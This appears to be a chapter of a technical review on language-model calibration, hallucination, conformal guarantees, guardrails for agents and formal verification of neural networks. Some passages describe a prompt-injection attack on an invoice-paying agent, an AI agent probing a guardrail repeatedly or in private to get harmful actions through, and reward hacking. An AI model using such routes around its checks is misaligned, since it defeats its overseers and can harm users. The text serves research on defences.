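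The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. The share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new (this estimation method goes back to Alan Turing). So about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text from the same source would give birthdays that are absent from the training text. A model that imitates the source faithfully will make such statements about as often, but can only guess the dates.

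Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". In their version, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here err is the model's error rate, sr is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, and $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday). $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With sr at 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, and the model must get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong.

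The theorem does not prove that calibration and honesty conflict, because $\delta$ is not the usual measure of calibration. It compares how often the model produces responses to which it assigns fairly high probability with how often those responses occur in real text. A small $\delta$ therefore means that the model imitates real text closely in this respect. A model that says "I don't know" whenever a name is unfamiliar makes no errors about those people, but it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, so $\delta$ is large and the formula permits an error rate of zero. The same model could be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. If asked to guess, it could name a date and give it a confidence of 1 in 365.

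The theorem doesn't forbid abstention. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use to most people, so the practical problem is to abstain when necessary without abstaining all the time.

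### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward it for guessing instead. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

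They propose taking away points for wrong answers. If the penalty is $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the test designer chooses, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9.

In an invented example, two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 70 of the answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. The first model guesses on those 30, and the second abstains.

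| Grading | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76 | 70 |
| 3 points off for each error | 4 | 70 |

Under the first scheme, the model with 24 false answers looks better than the one with none, and a company that wants to top the rankings will prefer it.

Exams for people have used such penalties, and researchers have tried them on language models before. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalties should go into the well-known benchmarks, because an extra test for hallucinations won't change much while all the others reward bluffing. They also recommend that the instructions state the threshold $t$. The best policy on every test is then to answer if the probability of being right is above $t$ and otherwise say "I don't know". A model can follow that policy only if it can estimate well how likely it is to be right.

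This is a convincing explanation of why companies would end up with models that bluff, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from test scores. Another possible cause, which Michael and colleagues mention, is that the people who rate a model's replies during training may prefer confident ones. Penalties would also be hard to use at the thresholds that matter for catastrophes. To make answering worthwhile only above 99.9999% confidence, a test would have to deduct 999,999 points for a wrong answer, and a model's score would then depend almost entirely on whether it made any mistakes.

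### Rewarding honest confidence

A more direct approach is to put a proper scoring rule into the training reward. Mehul Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and receives

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward for being right, and the second is a Brier penalty. A model with a probability $p$ of being right does best by reporting $c = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. So it pays both to be honest and to become more accurate. On a question the model gets right half the time, honesty earns 0.25 and a claim of 100% earns nothing.

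The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can make deliberate failure the better strategy. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier one, an honest attempt earns about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02.

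Researchers have since worked on three weaknesses of RLCR. One is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, whether or not the answers were right. Training therefore has few chances to reward low confidence when it is warranted. After RLCR training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so the hard-easy effect persisted.

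Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result. If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. The researchers then select examples so that every level of confidence appears equally often. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers but doesn't learn to imitate the reasoning that led to them.

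CALIBER separates a model's confidence that it can solve a problem from its confidence in a particular answer. The model states the first before reasoning, and the reward compares it with the model's success rate over many attempts. It states the second after answering, and the reward compares it with the result of that attempt. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, calibration on unfamiliar tests worsened for both of the models they trained.

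The remaining weakness is lower accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. It solved 59.5% of similar problems when rewarded only for correct answers, but 52.1% when trained with RLCR. Accuracy recovered to 56.7% with their own method, which has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The method penalises a gap between the two ratings when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

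The next table compares each method with training that rewards only right answers. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method and model | ECE on tasks like the training data | ECE on other tasks | Change in accuracy, in points (similar / other tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 | −2.0 / −1.6 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.16 | −0.3 / −0.3 |
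| CalibSFT then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.52 → 0.18 | +3.0 / +1.8 |
| CALIBER, 7-billion-parameter Cohere model | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.16 | −0.9 / −0.6 |

These improvements are large and have small downsides, and they partly carry over to tasks outside the models' training. They are evidence against the view that language models are inherently overconfident.

They look less impressive for catching errors. A standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On unfamiliar tasks, the RL-ARC version of Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.54, so most of its gain in calibration came from lowering its confidence overall. The newer Qwen3-8B did better, at 0.69. One of Finlay and colleagues' comparison methods had an excellent ECE of 0.023 on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.51.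 On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which their models got about 5% right, even the CALIBER versions had ECEs of 0.30 and 0.40.

None of these papers tries to calibrate models on very small probabilities, but a guardrail against catastrophes has to distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of 1%. Under the Brier score, reporting a probability $c$ when the true one is $p$ adds $(c-p)^2$ to the expected penalty. Reporting 1% instead of one in a million therefore loses only about 0.0001 points, against rewards that run up to 1, so training would do little to correct the error. The answer format can also be too coarse for such small risks. The finest scale that Wang and colleagues tried has steps of one percentage point, and in LifeEval the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers.

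### What models learn about themselves

A calibrated model might have learned to recognise when it doesn't know something, or it might have learned which topics it is bad at, as an observer with access to its test results could. Yax and colleagues tried to find out which. The difference matters because knowing which topics it is bad at wouldn't help the model on new topics.

The researchers used ten small open models and five sets of questions from science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options per question. For each set, they trained on about 90% of the questions and kept back whole topics for testing, such as ophthalmology and skin diseases in medicine. The models answered directly, without written reasoning. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option, which the researchers could measure exactly. To produce these predictions,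 they trained a probe at the end of the network and some adjustable weights inside the network.

Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics. Part of the difference may come from using a probe instead of stated percentages, but every model improved on every set.

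The researchers then compared the probe's estimates with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answer is on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model puts all the probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. If a model gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on the question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88.

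Training rewarded Qwen3.5-9B only for predicting its accuracy, but on medical questions its estimates correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, though its real accuracy was lower than that on many questions. In arithmetic, its estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

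Yax and colleagues suspected that the reason was distance from the training data. Their arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and easy additions, whereas ophthalmology has less in common with the other medical topics. To test this, they gave every model the test questions from all five sets. The models trained on arithmetic still tracked their accuracy in arithmetic, but in science and medicine they tracked consistency. The models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency everywhere. For individual questions too, the further a question was from its nearest neighbours in the training data, the closer the estimate was to consistency and the further from accuracy.

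The two abilities also develop at different times. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and then stayed stable. In science and medicine, accuracy tracking came later and only for the training questions. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, accuracy tracking largely disappeared but consistency tracking remained, so the probe wasn't just copying the final layer's output probabilities.

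Their explanation is that a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth. It can detect how settled a belief is on any topic, even one it has had no feedback on, but it can learn that it is often wrong about a topic only by having its answers marked. If it has picked up a false belief from its training text and holds it as firmly as a true one, there may be no internal sign of the error.

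In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee trained a separate program to estimate the confidence of Qwen2.5-7B. The program had an AUROC of 0.72 on problems like those in its training data, but only 0.51 on other tasks, which is barely better than chance.

Suppose developers train a guardrail to estimate risks, and it meets a kind of hazard that its training didn't cover. If Yax and colleagues are right, its confidence will mostly reflect how settled its answer is. It would then flag cases for help when its answer is unsettled, but let them through when its answer is settled and wrong. Amodei and colleagues worried about such confident failures in 2016.

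Consistency is still a useful guide, as the correlation of 0.81 on unfamiliar medical topics shows, and it should become a better one as models become more accurate. The study also tested only small models that picked an option without reasoning first, and reasoning might expose some of their errors. On unfamiliar tests, the smaller CALIBER model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points after reasoning its way to a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 after a wrong one. These adjustments are in the right direction but small compared with the errors that remain.

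## Does calibration survive new conditions and deliberate search?

Training a language model to report its confidence accurately lowers its average calibration error, but it guarantees nothing about the next batch of questions. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee for any model, even an overconfident one. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%.

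### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, and its developer will accept a 10% error rate. She proceeds as follows.

1. She sets aside 99 questions with known answers that the model didn't see in training.
2. She gives each question a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.7.
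4. For a new question, she returns every option whose score is at most 0.7, meaning every option to which the model gives at least 30%.

If the model gives the four options 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 95%, the set contains only that one. If it gives the four options 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, the set is empty.

The guarantee rests on an assumption called exchangeability, which is that the 99 old questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same source satisfy it. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th in a ranking of all 100 scores. The set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is among the 90 lowest, so the probability is 90%. With $n$ held-out questions, a target error rate $\alpha$ and no ties,

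$$P(\text{right answer in the set}) = \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The quality of the model appears nowhere in this argument. A bad model gives right answers low probabilities, which loosens the cut-off and makes the sets larger, sometimes so large that they contain nearly every option.

Conformal prediction still requires a huge amount of testing to guarantee a very low error rate. The cut-off exists only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$, so an error rate of one in a million takes 999,999 held-out examples. With fewer, the developer can keep the guarantee only by returning every possible answer.

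### What the average hides

The 90% is an average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

Nobody can guarantee 95% coverage for each patient without assumptions about the data. If patients differ on a continuous measurement such as weight, no earlier patient is exactly like the next one, so we can't rule out from the data that the next one is an exception. A method that kept the guarantee for every distribution would have to give ranges of infinite average width.

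Barber and colleagues also considered the weaker aim of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5% (0.5% divided by 10%). Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better, so the ranges have to be very wide. Developers can do better if they only want guarantees for a limited list of groups chosen in advance. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives such a guarantee for removing false claims from language models' answers.

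The same problem affects AI agents that use software tools. If an agent pays invoices, an attacker may hide text in an email to change the account that receives the money, which matters far more than a change to the wording of a message. In the tests reported in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on the share of all fields that an attacker changes therefore allows changes to about 8% of these. In one benchmark with a 10% limit, the overall rate of changed fields was 2.9%, but every attack on a field that determines where an action goes succeeded.

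Rahman and colleagues instead set a separate limit for each kind of field. With a 1% limit, attackers changed at most 0.3% of the destination fields for any of six models. However, the agents scored only 9% to 15% on utility. The detector in this comparison also had access to some of the attacker's text, which a detector in real use would not. Fields for passwords and other credentials were too rare to certify separately. With at most 22 held-out examples, the lowest limit anyone could guarantee averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model.

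### Guarantees for answers and for agents

A language model can word an answer in endless ways, so a list of possible answers is of little use. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead made the answer less specific until it was probably true. They had GPT-4 write an answer and split it into separate claims. Their best method scored each claim by how many times it appeared in five new answers to the same question. They then set a cut-off using answers they had checked by hand, and deleted every claim that scored below it.

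For short biographies, the filter raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to 80% and kept about half of the claims. One journalist's biography lost a date of birth and some award nominations but kept the account of his career. On questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points when the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it rose by a similar amount when the filter removed a tenth.

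An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter can meet any target by deleting everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that this often happens at high targets. Filtering also can't add a missing fact. Agents face a similar problem if the error limit is stricter than the model can meet. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compares ten methods for deciding when to act on a model's answers. It reports that none of them could act at all while keeping the running error rate below 20% or 25% on a set of questions the model got wrong about 28% of the time.

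For actions, the guarantee can be a limit on harm. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail to estimate the risk of each tap or swipe by an agent that operates a phone. They used held-out examples to set the risk threshold above which a second model steps in to cancel the action, ask the user or tell the agent to reconsider. On 150 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, the system handled 80% correctly, against 44% for AutoGLM, an agent with no guardrail. But the system's harm rate was no lower, at 4.4% against AutoGLM's 3.6%.

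The limit applies to harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, so the share among the actions it carries out can be higher. If the guardrail lets through only a tenth of the proposed actions, a 1% limit allows up to 10% of the actions carried out to be harmful.

An agent's task usually has many steps, and good confidence estimates for the steps don't give a good estimate for the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

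Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Combining all the steps into one calibration figure hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

Guarantees for separate steps can be combined by adding their maximum failure rates. If each of two steps fails at most 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, however the failures are related. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, used this rule for a system that detects attacks on computer networks and then identifies the type of attack. Each step produced a set of possible answers, and both sets contained the right answer 92.7% of the time on average, against a target of 90%. Meeting the same target over 50 steps would limit each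 step to an error rate of 0.2%, which would usually require much larger sets.

### When conditions change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several types of classifier on data increasingly different from their training data. Calibration generally got worse as the difference grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration on the more different data. Combining several separately trained networks helped most.

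Language models have the same problem to varying degrees. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports results for models calibrated on mathematics questions in one group of languages and tested in another. The calibration error was 0.14 for the models' token probabilities and 0.08 for a new method based on whether repeated answers agree. A variant of the method that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than plain token probabilities on new kinds of mathematics question. In the metacognition study by Yax and colleagues, models' estimates on unfamiliar topics mostly reflected how settled their answers were, which suggests one reason for such failures.

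Conformal guarantees don't hold under new conditions either, because the new data are no longer exchangeable with the held-out data. When Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims by a smaller model, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Mixing plausible false claims into the answers also pushed the share below the target. Adding enough similar claims to the held-out data fixed this, but left many more answers empty.

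When Li ran his system on network traffic from a different dataset, its sets never contained the right label in any of 12 tests, even though the model's top choice was still right up to 78% of the time. The model's scores had changed so much that almost no label passed the cut-off, and at least 96% of the sets were empty. An operator could at least notice the empty sets and send those cases to a human, but would get no such warning from a system that confidently returned one wrong answer.

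If developers know how conditions will change, they can adjust for it. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to held-out examples of kinds that are more common in use than in the held-out data. If payment apps supply 5% of the held-out actions but 20% of the actions in use, each held-out payment action counts four times. This assumes the risks within each app stay the same, and it can't help with an app missing from the held-out data.

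Another approach is to adjust the cut-off during use. Suppose the developer raises it by 0.09 after every miss and lowers it by 0.01 after every success. The cut-off can stay within a fixed range only if the rises and falls balance, which takes nine successes for every miss. The error rate in the long run is therefore 10%, wherever the questions come from. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that versions of this idea work even when an adversary chooses the data.

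But the developer has to learn the right answer after each case, and the system improves only by making mistakes, which is acceptable for exam questions but not for catastrophes. A system can also meet the long-run guarantee uselessly, by returning every option nine times out of ten and no options the tenth time.

Calibration has the same weakness. An adversary who controlled the weather could ruin a forecaster's record if he could predict each forecast. He would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every low forecast would be too low and every high one too high. However, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can beat this adversary by choosing her forecasts partly at random, with odds that depend on her past errors. The adversary may know her method and all her earlier forecasts, but he has to settle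 the weather before she makes her random choice. Her calibration error then shrinks towards zero whatever he does.

A weather forecaster can build a long, well-calibrated record without knowing any meteorology. Such a record is therefore weak evidence that a system understands what it is predicting, or that its next estimate will be useful.

### When an agent searches for gaps

An attacker can change a model's confidence without changing the question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated language models that answered alone, then showed them the same questions together with other models' unanimous wrong answers. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74% overall, and from 87% to 47% for a group of questions on which the models were already unsure. Giving more weight to some questions doesn't help, because the mix of questions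 hasn't changed. A system designed to act when its set contained exactly one answer, and otherwise ask a human, sometimes returned only the wrong answer and acted on it.

An AI agent with a harmful goal could also get past a guardrail by trying repeatedly, like a user who keeps asking until a model stops refusing. If the guardrail wrongly passes each harmful action with an independent 1% chance, at least one of 1,000 will almost certainly get through. To keep the chance of any getting through below 1%, the guardrail could wrongly pass only about one harmful action in 100,000. Good calibration on ordinary traffic doesn't prevent this, because the agent chooses which actions to propose.

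Calibrated estimates can stay accurate when an agent searches for actions. Suppose a guardrail is calibrated at every level of risk, and the agent draws its options at random from the same source as the calibration data. If the agent then picks one using only the guardrail's estimates, an action with an estimated risk of 0.1% has a 0.1% risk. This can fail when the agent has information the guardrail lacks, when it generates unusual actions, or when the estimates are right only on average.

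To see why being right on average isn't enough, suppose 1,000 answers all have a true quality of 50, and a judge scores them with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will typically be about 82, although that answer is no better than the others. A calibrated judge would have given every answer 50. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this effect. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance $v$ and average zero, the best-scoring of $K$ candidates is overrated on average by at most

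$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}.$$

In the example, this is 37 points for 1,000 candidates and 53 for a million, so the overrating keeps growing with more search, but slowly.

AI companies face this problem when they train language models. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to get high scores from it. With enough training, the language model may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

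One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), with methods such as using the lowest score or subtracting points when the models disagree. Using the lowest score resembles the cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, who leave open how well an approximate version would resist an agent that exploits its errors.

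Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models worked better than single ones, especially if the models were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. However, language models could still exploit errors that all the reward models shared.

Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much averaging helps. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

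$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

The table shows the typical error of the average, as a percentage of one judge's typical error.

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 95% |

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, adding another 95 hardly helps. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were worth about one and a half independent ones. Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the shared error, since judges who all make the same mistake agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

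Afrin and Shihab also had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and had five judges score them. The solution with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single judge typically achieved. But 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. They also tried to certify a limit on how much the judges overrate solutions, but with 80 held-out problems the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of solutions.

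If the agent has to search by trying actions on the guardrail itself, operators can see the blocked actions and shut it down, which is the advantage Barak sees in detection. But the agent may be able to search in private, as attackers on image classifiers do with a substitute network. The guardrail's average error rate would then offer little protection. Operators would need to know that no harmful action available to the agent gets a low risk estimate, which requires robustness as well as calibration.

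## Can robustness be proved for large neural networks?

Researchers prove the robustness of neural networks in two main ways. Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's output when its input varies within a given range. It works through the network's arithmetic, so it tends to get harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions for noisy copies of an input. It works for networks of any size, but its guarantees are statistical and cover only certain kinds of change to the input.

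### Following a range through a network

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented steering controller with two of them:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The input $x$ is the car's position in its lane, between −1 and 1, and $y$ is the steering command. As $x$ rises from 0 to 0.5, $y$ rises with it, then stays at 0.5. Suppose the engineers want a proof that $y$ never exceeds 0.6.

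The simplest method replaces every number with an interval. The first neuron outputs between 0 and 1. The other neuron receives between −1.5 and 0.5, so it outputs between 0 and 0.5. The command $y$ is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows the first neuron to output 1 while the other outputs 0. That can't happen, since the same $x$ feeds both.

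Such errors grow with depth. Suppose the engineers chain several copies of the controller and feed $4y - 1$ from each copy into the next, so that the true input to each copy stays between −1 and 1. No copy outputs more than 0.5, but the interval method gives upper limits of 1, 3, 11, 43 and 171 for the first five copies.

Better verifiers use sloping lines as limits instead of constants. For $x$ between −1 and 1, ReLU($x$) is never above $(x+1)/2$, and ReLU($x - 0.5$) is never below $(x-0.5)/2$. Therefore

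$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x-0.5}{2} = 0.75.$$

The limit is tighter because the lines keep track of how each neuron depends on $x$, and here the $x$ terms cancel.

Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is negative, both neurons output 0, so $y$ is 0. If $x$ is zero or more, the first neuron outputs $x$ and the other outputs at least $x - 0.5$, so $y$ is at most 0.5. The two cases cover every possible $x$, so the proof is complete. This method, called branch-and-bound, calculates limits for each case and splits a case further only if its limits are too loose. If the verifier finds an input that breaks the property, it reports that input as a counterexample.

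### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

Each split fixes whether one neuron is on (its total is positive) or off. A network with 300 undecided neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limited size of the networks that exact methods could handle to this exponential growth.

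Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But every known method for finding a counterexample or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable.

The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Solving a typical puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy many clauses, such as "A or B or not C", at once. One part of the network checks the clauses, and another part rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. The network can then give a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always exact and fast could quickly solve every such puzzle.

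NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and networks in actual use may be much easier to verify. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced, delays splitting a neuron until necessary, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that the split is often unnecessary. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out fast, inexact methods. If the engineers had needed $y$ to stay below 0.8, the sloping lines would have proved it without splitting. Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify.

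### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in the annual VNN-COMP competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping-line limits with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on eight groups of tasks.

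| What the networks do | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a small drone stable | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Advise pilots how to avoid a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify small images (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
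| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Compute artificial test functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Classify photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't determine whether a proof is possible. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property for VGG16 and only 62% for the transformers. The drone controller is by far the smallest network in the table, but only two of the 13 competing tools proved anything about it.

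The number of neurons that the allowed inputs leave undecided matters more. If a change to a few pixels can't switch any neuron on or off, the network behaves like the simple linear classifier from the panda example, and one pass of arithmetic shows whether the property holds. The VGG16 properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input numbers. For one set of tasks in the competition, the designers isolated this effect by rewriting networks to compute exactly the same function with more undecided neurons, which made the same properties harder to prove.

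Verification also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. If a network has two inputs, a verifier can divide their range into thousands of small squares and check each one, even if the network has 67 million parameters. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each input's range in half would give $2^{3072}$ boxes, which is too many to check.

Sometimes a property can't be proved because it is false. For the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

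Vibecheck, which came second, scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. AI may therefore speed up the development of verifiers, as it has already sped up proofs about ordinary software.

### Whether to trust the verifier

A proof from a faulty verifier can be worse than no proof. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and Agate gave 955. Not all of these were false proofs. Agate's developers attributed its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

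False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples and harder to catch. A counterexample is easy to check, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that an independent program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. For now, the organisers try to catch false proofs by including tasks with known answers and tasks with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find.

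Rounding is another source of error. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so results very close to the limit can depend on the machine. A proof that ignores rounding therefore applies to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Hatfield-Dodds raised the same problem about proofs of a model's weights. It can be solved, since the third-placed tool, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

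### The price in accuracy

Developers can make a network easier to verify by adding a penalty during training whenever the calculated limits on its outputs allow a wrong answer. The competition included six image classifiers trained this way. Their certified accuracy is the share of test images that they classify correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds per image, that no allowed change to the image alters the answer.

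| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

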